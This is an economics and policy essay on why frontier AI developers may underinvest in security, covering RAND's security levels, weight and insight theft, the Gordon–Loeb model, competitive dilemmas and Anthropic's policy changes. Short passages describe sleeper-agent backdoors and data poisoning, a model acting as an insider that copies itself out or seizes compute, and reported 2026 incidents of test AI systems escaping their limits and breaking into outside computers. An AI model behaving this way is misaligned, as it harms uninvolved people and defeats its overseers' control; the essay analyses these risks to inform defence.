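# Security investment in frontier AI: why it may be underprovided, and how subsidy and help between countries could raise the baseline

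## What frontier AI developers have to protect and how security is graded

Frontier AI security is the practice of protecting the most capable AI systems, and the know-how and machines behind them, from theft and tampering. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. There are few of them, mostly private, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each pays for its own security, but much of the harm from a failure could fall on others. A stolen model might help someone attack a hospital's computers or design a pathogen, and most of the victims would have no connection to the company that lost it. This raises the question of whether the companies spend enough on security and whether governments should help pay for it. The answer depends on what there is to steal and how well the companies guard it today.

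### What an attacker could take or damage

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), concentrated on weights because they are the product of everything costly that goes into a model: the chips, the data and the engineers' improvements. It cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the cost of frontier training runs close to $1 billion.

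A thief avoids that cost but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the layout of the network that the weights fill, but an expert may be able to work that out from the weights.

A developer whose weights are copied still has the original but cannot undo the theft, because the thief can make unlimited copies. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this when someone else runs a stolen copy. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on guarding data centres and weights, that the new holder can even undo the training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares stolen weights to open-weight models, whose developers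 publish the weights on purpose, and adds that stolen weights might come with none of the mitigations. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

A model's weights contain the capability of that one model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how for building models, and they carry over to later models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the weights report, includes among them network designs, methods of cleaning data, ways of improving a model after its main training, and techniques for running it cheaply. With such improvements, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every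 eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Their example of a valuable insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A spy who had obtained it before publication could have made every later model far more usable, though the spy would not have gained a working model. An insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so a criminal gang would usually gain more from weights. A rival state with its own data centres could use both weights and insights.

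A model's capabilities can also be copied without a break-in. In distillation, someone asks a model a large number of questions, often through the ordinary customer interface, and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that six China-based firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Securing the weights file does little to prevent distillation, and limiting how much each customer can ask is more effective.

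Developers also have to protect their infrastructure: the data centres, the training code and data, and the systems that answer customers. An attacker who gains access to it may prefer tampering to theft. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers manipulated a model's output with as few as 100 poisoned training examples, and 2024 work on "sleeper agent" models, which pass safety tests and misbehave only when given a chosen trigger. Both were research demonstrations rather than attacks on a developer. Such tampering matters more as developers use existing models to help build new ones, since a corrupted model could pass on its flaws. Thiergart adds that a rival would still be tempted to sabotage a developer after catching up, when it had little left to steal.

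The same talk also raises the possibility of the model itself acting as an insider. A model with access to a company's code and machines might try to copy itself to outside computers or seize computing resources. Several of the measures that stop a dishonest employee would also hinder the model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND graded defences by the attackers they can stop. It interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 distinct ways of gaining access to model weights, and asked how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. It then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which the corresponding attack became realistic. The attackers' resources below follow RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

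| Level | Attacker it can likely stop | Resources behind one attack | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of who opened what |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; mandatory outside reviews |
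| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, state backing | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; encryption of weights even while in use |
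| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years of work, up to $1 billion, state backing | Weights on a completely isolated network; very few trusted suppliers |

The attacker's budget grows a millionfold from the lowest security level to the highest, and the kind of defence required changes too. SL1 and SL2 require ordinary security practices, applied well and everywhere. At SL3, a company has to assume that the attacker already has some access to its systems, so it reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. At SL4, it no longer trusts software at critical points and moves the controls into hardware.

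Limiting how fast data can leave the storage system gives guards time to notice a theft. Frontier weights fill terabytes, and if the only connection out carries one megabyte a second (an illustrative speed, not RAND's figure), a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to leave. RAND's experts disagreed about the measure, which some thought extremely useful and nearly free of side effects and others thought useless and crippling.

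At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the company needs them to serve customers. How to combine that service with SL5 protection was still a research problem in 2024. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an Institute for Security and Technology page for a group working towards SL5, also places current best practice below that level. There is now a written standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

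The security levels are cumulative, and strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. An excellent firewall will not protect the weights if a forgotten second copy sits on a less secure server. The upper levels are also less certain than the lower ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some held that SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale also grades only resistance to theft of weights. RAND left sabotage outside its scope, so a model with a high grade could still have been tampered with.

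RAND scored what each class of attacker could do in 2024 and expected some of those scores to change. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after April 2026, reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours, and argues that AI tools are speeding attackers up. If that is right, a ten-person gang with such tools may already be more capable than the attacker RAND had in mind for SL3.

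### Why insights are harder to contain

A company can keep its model weights on a few servers and monitor access to them, since most people who work with a model never need to read the file itself. Insights are harder to contain. The same training method may exist as code on a laptop, in an internal document, in a chat thread and in the heads of thirty researchers, who can resign. Insights can also be very small. Participants in RAND's workshop observed that the idea behind the transformer, the network design on which today's language models rest, is compact enough for someone to pick up from an overheard phone call.

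Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore built a parallel scale of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. They drew on 20 experts and catalogued 44 routes of attack. Six are new, including drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and the risk from former employees. The experts thought several of the 44 were feasible even for amateurs, because those routes depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

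The main remedy is to compartmentalise the know-how so that few people hold more than a piece of it. At ISL2, teams do this informally by sharing sensitive research only with those who need it. ISL3 requires formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, and bans personal devices for AI research. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and the company restricts foreign travel and reviews what employees post online. At ISL5, the company bans remote work on the protected insights, bars anyone from working across the top compartments, and provides living quarters on site.

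At that point a research company would have to work very differently, since its staff make progress largely by combining ideas across teams. The workshop's experts broadly agreed on the burdens of such measures and the protection they give, but disagreed about whether a given secret justified them. Those who doubted the more expensive physical measures, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals, had backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity, while most of the experts from intelligence work thought such measures essential against states. A developer can choose different levels for different assets. It could reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it judged the weights the more likely target.

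### Where developers stand now

Developers publish little about how well they guard their models, and almost every overall grade in circulation is an outsider's judgement.

Thiergart co-leads the Security Level 5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few might have begun on parts of SL4, and some seemed much lower. Thiergart offered this as a personal estimate, "not publicly stated anywhere". Google made one of the rare statements from a developer that same year, when its documentation for Gemini 2.5 described the model as "aligned with RAND SL2". AI Frontiers, which reported Google's statement, thought it impossible to say exactly which level any company was operating at.

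About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the companies broadly at SL3. It cites details from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had adopted one SL4 measure, a rule that only approved programs may run, and had limited outgoing data as SL4 specifies, though in the network rather than in hardware. Security has probably improved somewhat since 2025, but two people's impressions a year apart are a poor measure of how much.

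The same essay lists lapses that cast doubt on an SL3 grade. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through an outside contractor's access, on the day the company began a limited release. A month earlier Anthropic had exposed information about that model through a misconfigured publishing system, and then accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code product. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained information about its technology. None of these accounts describes a theft of weights. Still, a company can have most of a level's measures in place and fail on one of them. The contractor incident involved supplier security, for which RAND asks for a review at SL2 and for suppliers as secure as the company itself at SL3.

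The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that security varies across the industry. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. A former member of Anthropic's security team gave a pessimistic talk about the field as a whole, titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

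How worrying this is depends on which security level a given model needs, a question RAND deliberately left open. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on companies' safety claims, argued that SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time, since criminals might otherwise steal and publish the weights. It added that real assurance would require SL5.

### How long the higher levels would take

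*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a field-wide agenda, estimates that developers can reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. It estimates that SL5 would take at least five years and active government support. Part of the reason is that an SL5 developer needs isolated sites and new kinds of data centre, which are slow and costly to build, and help from counterintelligence services, which no company can hire.

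These are round numbers based on expert judgement, so they deserve some caution. The agenda's first estimate is hard to reconcile with the view that developers are already at SL3. Its authors either rate current security lower than the essay does or expect more from a company before grading it SL3. Three of the twelve also work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers and governments and could profit from the partnerships the agenda recommends. The paper discloses this, and its reviewers could see the disclosure. This commercial interest is a reason to want a second estimate from people who don't share it, though it doesn't make the estimate of five years wrong.

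The Security Level 5 Task Force has a shorter timeline. In May 2025 it aimed to give American developers the option of deploying SL5 within three years, or by about mid-2028, whereas five years from the agenda's publication is 2031 at the earliest. The two dates conflict less than they seem to, because the task force's date is a target and having the option to deploy SL5 is some way short of having a working SL5 data centre.

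### Some terms from economics

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, a household that burns damp wood for heat sends smoke into its neighbours' homes.

A public good is something one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for everyone who walks by. A club good can also be shared without running out, but only members can use it. Showing a subscription television channel to one more household costs nothing extra, but only households that pay can watch it.

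Free riding means benefiting from something others paid for without contributing, like a tenant who uses the light in a shared stairwell but never helps pay for the bulbs. In AI security, the baseline is the minimum level of protection that every frontier developer has. If every flat in a building has at least a deadbolt, the deadbolt is the baseline, even if some flats also have alarms.

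## Why a developer may spend too little on its own security

Frontier developers own something valuable and do spend money on guarding it. The claim that they spend too little rests on who bears the loss when security fails. In steps, the argument is:

1. Much of the loss from a breach falls on people other than the developer.
2. A developer weighs mainly its own loss when it sets its security budget.
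3. Competition penalises a developer that spends more than its rivals or slows down alone.
4. Developers therefore spend less on security than society would choose.

Security spending is at the best level for society when an extra dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss, counting everyone's losses. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 5% chance of losing $100 is an expected loss of $5.

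A developer may spend too little on security for two separate reasons. It may ignore the losses a breach would cause others, and caution may mean losing customers to a less careful company. The first would lead it to underspend even if it had no rivals, and the second could do so even if it cared about everyone's losses. Nevo gives the same two reasons in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for thinking that market forces won't secure AI on their own.

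### Why a low security level doesn't settle the matter

The best outside guesses put frontier developers at around SL3, well short of SL5. That alone doesn't prove they spend too little, because a low level of security can be the right one if the next level up would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Most people don't hire a night guard for their house, and they are probably right, even though a guard would prevent some burglaries.

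Security can also be weak for reasons unrelated to incentives. Some protections don't exist yet, and others take years to build however willing the buyer is. Inexperience may matter as well. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Lohn (2026) described the American developers as "relative upstarts" who have seldom been the targets of sophisticated espionage. Lohn also thinks that China had only limited motives to steal AI until recently, and that this is changing as the leading models become useful for hacking. If so, a security budget that made sense two years ago may be too small now simply because the company hasn't adjusted it to the greater threat. Warnings and advice might fix that without any subsidy.

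To show that a developer underspends for these reasons, someone would have to find a security measure that it could adopt now but hasn't. The measure would have to cost less than the expected losses it prevents for everyone, including the developer, but more than those it prevents for the developer alone. Checking this requires knowing the measure's price, how much it changes the chance of a breach, and how much each party would lose in one. Developers publish little of this information.

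Drawing on consultations with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, Gekker and colleagues called for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Their call is some evidence that such measures exist, but it rests on expert judgement rather than measurement. It would be more informative to see whether a developer spends more on security once it bears more of the loss itself. The events of summer 2026 provided a rough test.

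### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should pay to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. They described the company's situation with three numbers:

- the loss the company suffers if a breach happens
- the probability that someone attacks
- the vulnerability *v*, which is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company adds no further security

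*L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability of an attack. Without further security, the company's expected loss is *v* × *L*, where *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds.

Spending an amount *z* lowers the probability of a successful attack from *v* to a smaller number, which Gordon and Loeb wrote as *S*(*z*, *v*). The company's net benefit is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends:

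[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

Early security spending goes to basic protections and removes a lot of risk. If each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, the company should keep spending until the next dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Their best-known result is that, for two broad families of the function *S*, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% of the expected loss, and is often much less. The expected loss is *v* × *L*, which is usually far smaller than the loss from an actual breach. The University of Maryland's business school was still recommending the rule to executives as a budgeting benchmark in Maryland Smith Research (2026).

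More vulnerable information doesn't always deserve more protection. In one of the two families, a company with $400,000 at stake should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 10%, because the information is already fairly safe, or above about 70%, because protection costs too much for the little it achieves. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company's plan to sell one of its divisions, which can leak through so many people that monitoring them all isn't worth the cost. Some algorithmic insights look similar. If thirty researchers know an idea that fits into one sentence, a developer that spends little on guarding it may be making the right choice, even from society's point of view.

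Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend on security rises with the size of the loss from a breach. Their model also covers externalities if we replace the company's loss with the total loss, including harm to outsiders. So when a breach harms outsiders, the best amount for society is higher than the best amount for the company, unless the total loss is too small to justify any spending.

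The gap can shrink, or even reverse, when attackers choose between targets. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extended the model to attackers who switch targets when one becomes harder to attack. A company that diverts an attack to a rival counts this as a full success even though society gains little or nothing, so it has a reason to spend too much. This could matter for frontier AI, where a thief who wants any top model can pick the least protected developer. The paper also used legal cases to gauge how large the harm to outsiders is and how much of it the law makes companies bear.

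### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attack on a developer is certain to come, and the probability that it succeeds is

0.10 / (0.02*z* + 1)

where *z* is the developer's security spending in millions of dollars. With no spending, the probability of a breach is 10%. A breach would cost the developer $2 billion and cost everyone together, including the developer, $18 billion.

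The formula belongs to one of Gordon and Loeb's two families. With both amounts in millions, the best spending for a given loss *L* is (√(0.10 × 0.02 × *L*) − 1) / 0.02. For the developer's own loss of 2,000, the square root is 2 and the best spending is 50. For the total loss of 18,000, the square root is 6 and the best spending is 250.

| | Developer's choice | Society's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $50 million | $250 million |
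| Probability of a breach | 5% | about 1.7% |
| Developer's expected loss from a breach | $100 million | about $33 million |
| Everyone else's expected loss | $800 million | about $267 million |
| Developer's cost, including spending | $150 million | about $283 million |
| Total cost, including spending | $950 million | $550 million |

Once the developer has spent $50 million, the next $1 million would reduce its own expected loss by about $1 million, so it has no reason to spend more. That same $1 million would reduce other people's expected losses by about $8 million. If the developer spent the amount that is best for society, it would be about $133 million worse off and everyone else would be about $533 million better off. Those who benefit could in principle compensate the developer four times over, but they are scattered and most don't know they are among them.

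The size of the gap depends heavily on how much of the loss falls on others. If the total loss were $4.5 billion instead of $18 billion, the best level of spending for society would be $100 million. That is still twice what the developer would choose to spend, but the case for a large subsidy would be much weaker. The developer would spend nothing if its own loss were below $500 million.

In practice, security spending often comes in large steps, such as a new isolated data centre. Suppose a developer has spent $50 million, and the only further option is a $200 million package that would cut the risk to 1.7%. The developer would refuse it because its own expected losses would fall by only about $67 million, even though society's would fall by $600 million. A developer may therefore stop well short of a level of security that is worth reaching for society, even if it was willing to pay for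 every smaller improvement before that.

Gordon and Loeb didn't design their model for this subject. They excluded national assets and catastrophic losses because they assumed a company that cares only about average outcomes. Most people would pay more than the formula suggests to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, which would push society's choice above $250 million and widen the gap. The model also treats the probability of an attack as fixed, although attackers respond to what they see. The example illustrates how an externality produces underspending, but its figures aren't estimates of what any actual developer should spend.

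### How much of the loss falls on others

A developer may lose a lot if its model weights are stolen. A competitor who stole them could sell the same service without paying for the training. Customers might leave, and the developer's reputation might suffer. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, accepted that such incentives are real. It said they might be enough to take companies to SL3, and some perhaps to SL4, but called it very unlikely that they would take any company to SL5.

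If that is roughly right, the externality argument matters most at the highest security levels. A developer has reason to stop ordinary criminals, because they threaten its own business. But the expensive measures at SL4 and SL5 are aimed at states, which may want a model for hacking or weapons research and may never compete for the developer's customers.

Commercial losses from a theft also fade quickly. Lohn estimates that Chinese models have tended to trail the leading American models by about half a year. If so, a Chinese company that stole a leading model would gain about six months, after which the developer would probably be selling something better. Harm to outsiders can last longer, because a model that is good at designing pathogens stays dangerous after it has lost its commercial value.

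The half-year gap also weakens the argument. If freely available models reach the same ability six months later, the theft only brings the danger forward. An estimate of the external loss should count only the harm that wouldn't have happened anyway, which here is the harm done during those six months. That may be much less than all the harm the model could ever do. Six months could still be valuable, since governments and companies could use the time to fix vulnerable software or prepare other defences.

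Sabotage is a clearer case of an externality. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a flaw in a model so it can exploit the flaw in a future war. The flaw doesn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it.

In 2026, AI systems that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped the limits their developers had set and broke into the computers of outside organisations. Some of the harm fell on people who had no part in the tests. The incidents are good evidence that a developer's failures can harm outsiders, but the systems weren't stolen, so the incidents don't show how the losses from a theft would be divided between the developer and others.

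### Whose losses a developer counts

Limited liability is one reason a developer may ignore part of the harm. Shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a disaster costs more than the company is worth, the victims bear the rest, even if a court orders the company to pay for all of it. The company therefore has less reason to prevent such a disaster than the size of the harm would suggest.

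Limited liability matters less for the largest developers. Anthropic (2026) announced a funding round that valued the company at $965 billion. A loss of $18 billion, as in the example, would be less than 2% of that, so shareholders would bear nearly all of it if the law made the company pay. Limited liability would matter only in a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, such as a severe pandemic. For smaller disasters, it matters more whether the victims could trace the harm to a stolen model and win in court.

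Customers also press developers to improve security, but mainly to protect themselves. A bank that sends its documents to an AI company wants those documents kept secret and the service kept running. If a spy copies the model's weights, the bank's documents may still be safe. Some measures, such as controlling who can log in to the company's servers, protect both the documents and the weights. Putting the weights on an isolated network protects against theft, but the bank might notice only a slower or more expensive service.

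A company's leaders may also care about outsiders for their own sake, but the company will still spend too little unless it gives outsiders' losses the same weight as its own. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it wants the benefits of its models to exceed their costs for the world at large. If it fully acted on this, it would count everyone's losses and choose the higher level of spending in the example. If it gave other people's losses a quarter of the weight it gave its own, it would spend about $123 million, which is more than twice what it would spend if it counted only its own losses and about half of the higher level.

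Even a well-intentioned company that supplies an AI model to others may not be able to collect the full value of making it safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that a supplier may underinvest in safety for this reason, though the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks.

### Two companies and a delayed release

Competition can discourage a developer from improving its security even when the improvement would save it more than it costs. In another invented example, two companies, A and B, can each release a new model now or delay it for three months to improve security. Delaying reduces a company's own expected loss from a breach by $100 million and costs it $40 million in postponed sales. If only one company delays, it also loses $200 million in business to the other.

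The table gives each company's result in millions of dollars, compared with both releasing at once.

| | B delays | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A: +60, B: +60 | A: −140, B: +200 |
| **A releases at once** | A: +200, B: −140 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B delays, A earns $60 million by delaying and $200 million by releasing at once. If B releases at once, A loses $140 million by delaying and nothing by releasing too. A therefore does better by releasing at once whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both release and gain nothing, although each would have been $60 million better off if both had delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the harm to outsiders, so the full loss from rushing is larger.

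Competition does damage in this example only when a company that delays loses more than $60 million of business, which is what it gains from better security. If only $50 million were at stake, each company would do better to delay, whatever the other did.

The outcome also depends on how regulators and customers treat a company that rushes alone. Suppose it still wins $200 million of business but loses $160 million because regulators and government customers stop trusting it. Its net gain is $40 million, less than the $60 million it would get if both companies delayed. Each company would now prefer to delay if it was confident that the other would too. But if A expects B to rush, A will still rush, because delaying alone would cost it $140 million. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Good evidence that the rival will delay can solve an assurance game, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma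 the same evidence only makes rushing more profitable.

Whether either game describes real developers depends on how much security slows them down. Many measures, such as requiring better logins or removing stray copies of the weights, barely slow a company. The measures most likely to do so are near the top of the scale, such as isolated networks and strict limits on which researchers can share ideas. In the 2024 talk, the speaker guessed that the highest security might take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said this figure wasn't carefully calibrated. A company that spent that much while its rivals didn't would be at a serious disadvantage.

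Money alone is probably not the obstacle to lower levels of security. Lohn argues that companies with revenue above $500 million, the threshold in a California AI law, can afford some security spending without an excessive burden. Anthropic reported that it put its third tier of safeguards, ASL-3, in place alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but it was less confident about higher tiers. Both accounts fit the view that competition matters only once security becomes expensive or slow.

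### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, promised that if a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would put stricter safeguards in place before continuing, including safeguards against theft of the weights. If the company couldn't do so, it would pause. These promises didn't depend on what other companies did.

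In February 2026 Anthropic replaced earlier safety commitments. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies a collective action problem as the company's main justification. The overall risk depends on every frontier developer, so a company that stopped development alone could fall behind while the danger continued. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to bind the company "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

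The current version, in force since July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The separation is clearest for security. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and it recommends the same for models that could automate AI research. But it doesn't promise to follow these recommendations if other developers don't. Its own plans include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and funding ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers.

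This is unusually direct evidence for the argument, because a developer, Anthropic, has described the security it thinks the world would need and said it cannot commit to providing it unilaterally. Anthropic could still provide some of that security without committing to it. It had already adopted at least one SL4 measure by February 2026, and it may adopt more.

Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. It said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that this uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also cited RAND's view that SL5 was out of reach for now, an obstacle that would remain even if Anthropic had no competitors. A company that wants to relax a promise also has an interest in blaming its rivals. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer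 pauses while less careful ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic also set out when it would still delay a model, and these conditions resemble the strategy of a player in an assurance game.

- If Anthropic has a model that could automate AI research, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
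- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches their overall protection.
- If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. The conditional promises are weaker because they depend on evidence about competitors' security, which competitors have good reason to keep secret. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions hold.

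In an earlier revision, in May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month. Anthropic argued that few employees would be capable of stealing a model, and that dangerous use was more likely to come from people tricking the model into answering. This may have been a sensible decision about where the risk lay, or Anthropic may have narrowed a promise just as it became expensive to keep. An outsider would need Anthropic's estimates of the risk and the cost to tell which it was.

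Other developers had promised less than Anthropic when Nevo compared them in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measure, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have changed their plans since. The comparison still weakens a simple version of the argument that competition makes developers spend too little on security, because Anthropic faced the same rivals and had promised more for over two years.

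### How developers reacted to the 2026 incidents

After the break-ins became public in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training or testing for weeks, and developers moved staff onto security work. They did this in a highly competitive market and before any new law required it. So even under strong competition, a company will accept delay when a failure is serious enough.

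The reactions also fit the Gordon–Loeb model. A company learns from an incident that its systems are more vulnerable than it thought, or that a failure will cost it more. Either discovery raises the amount worth spending in its own interest. Because the incidents were public and it was clear which companies were responsible, customers, governments and employees could hold the developers to account, which turned some of the harm to outsiders into a loss for the developers.

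The pauses don't show that the developers now spend enough on security. They acted after the harm had happened, and society would have preferred them to act before. A pause of a few weeks is also a much smaller commitment than the years of work that SL5 would require. And because the two largest rivals slowed down in the same summer, neither had to fear that the other would use the whole time to pull ahead. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if it had to slow down alone.

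Theft of weights would also be much harder to notice than a break-in at another organisation. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues that victims never detect most attacks by states, citing leaked American intelligence records that list many targets missing from public reports. A state that copied a model would want to keep the theft secret. If the developer did not notice, it would lose no customers and face no questions from regulators, so nothing would prompt it to pause or spend more on security.

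## Which parts of security are public goods

The Gordon–Loeb model explains why a developer might buy too little protection, but it assumes the protection is already available to buy. Parts of SL5 were still unsolved research problems when RAND described it. Whether anyone will pay to solve such problems is a separate question from whether developers buy enough existing protection.

Advocates of public money for AI security often conflate two claims. The first is that security has external benefits, because a developer that protects its weights also makes other people safer. The second is that security knowledge is a public good, because once somebody has worked out how to protect weights, every developer can use the method.

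A guard may protect people outside the company from harm, but can work at only one data centre at a time. A cheaper method of encrypting weights could be used by every developer at once, and would be useful to them even if a theft could never harm anyone else. Paying for more guards wouldn't produce that kind of knowledge, and developers would still have to install a new design after it was published.

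### Why companies underfund research

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the modern theory of public goods in 1954, on just two and a half pages, as Pickhardt (2009) notes in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*. It is worth making one more padlock if a single buyer values it above its cost. When many people use the same thing together, what counts is the sum of its values to all of them. Society should keep adding to a public good until

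*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ = *c*

where *b*₁ is what the next unit is worth to the first person, *b*₂ what it is worth to the second, and so on, and *c* is what it costs. Voluntary payments usually stop short of that point because of free riding. Asking people what the good is worth to them doesn't solve the problem, since anyone whose answer determines their bill has a reason to understate it.

Richard Nelson applied similar reasoning to basic research in 1959. In his later *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, he held that such research is valuable because it makes later inventions possible, often across a wide but unpredictable range. A company that pays for the research profits only from the inventions it can use or sell.

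Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect companies to spend too little on research:

- Research is risky, and companies can't easily insure against failure. An insurer that paid out whenever a project failed would weaken the researchers' reason to succeed.
- The company that pays can capture only part of the value. Using a discovery tends to reveal it, staff take it to other employers, and no patent can cover every later idea that builds on it.
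- A discovery costs the same whether one data centre uses it or a thousand do. Once it exists, the best price for society is zero, but a price of zero gives nobody a reason to pay for the discovery.

Arrow also pointed out that information is hard to sell, because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Security research is probably even harder to sell, because a developer that shows rivals how its new protection works may also show them where its old protection was weak.

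The shortfall should be largest for research with no quick commercial use. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* predicts that companies will fix failures that drive customers away, such as a chatbot that gives bad service, but will leave gaps in defences against states, which would probably take years of research. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, likewise argues that AI companies do too little safety research because the costs come early and rivals share the benefits. Trout works for an AI insurance company and thinks the right insurance arrangement could help. Both sources apply a general theory to AI and don't measure the shortfall.

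The theory predicts that companies will do some research, but too little. *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that American companies spend about $463 billion a year on research and development, against $138 billion from the public sector. It still argues that total spending is far too low. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, concedes that public support faces serious theoretical objections, but finds that the evidence favours it in general. Neither finding shows that a particular security project needs public money, which would require some reason to think companies won't pay for it themselves.

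### Sorting particular cases

Two questions decide what kind of good each of these is.

| Case | Does use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guard at one data centre | Yes | Yes | Private, with external benefits |
| A published design for tamper-resistant hardware | No | No | Public |
| Classified threat intelligence | No, unless it leaks | Yes | Club |
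| A patented security chip | The design: no. Each chip: yes | Yes, while the patent lasts | Excludable |
| A patch to shared open-source software | No | No | Public |

Guards are the easiest security measure to mistake for a public good. The safety that comes from fewer thefts is a public good because nobody can be excluded from it, but the developer is buying a guard's time, and an hour spent at one site does not protect another. A government that wanted more guarding would have to pay for it separately at each site.

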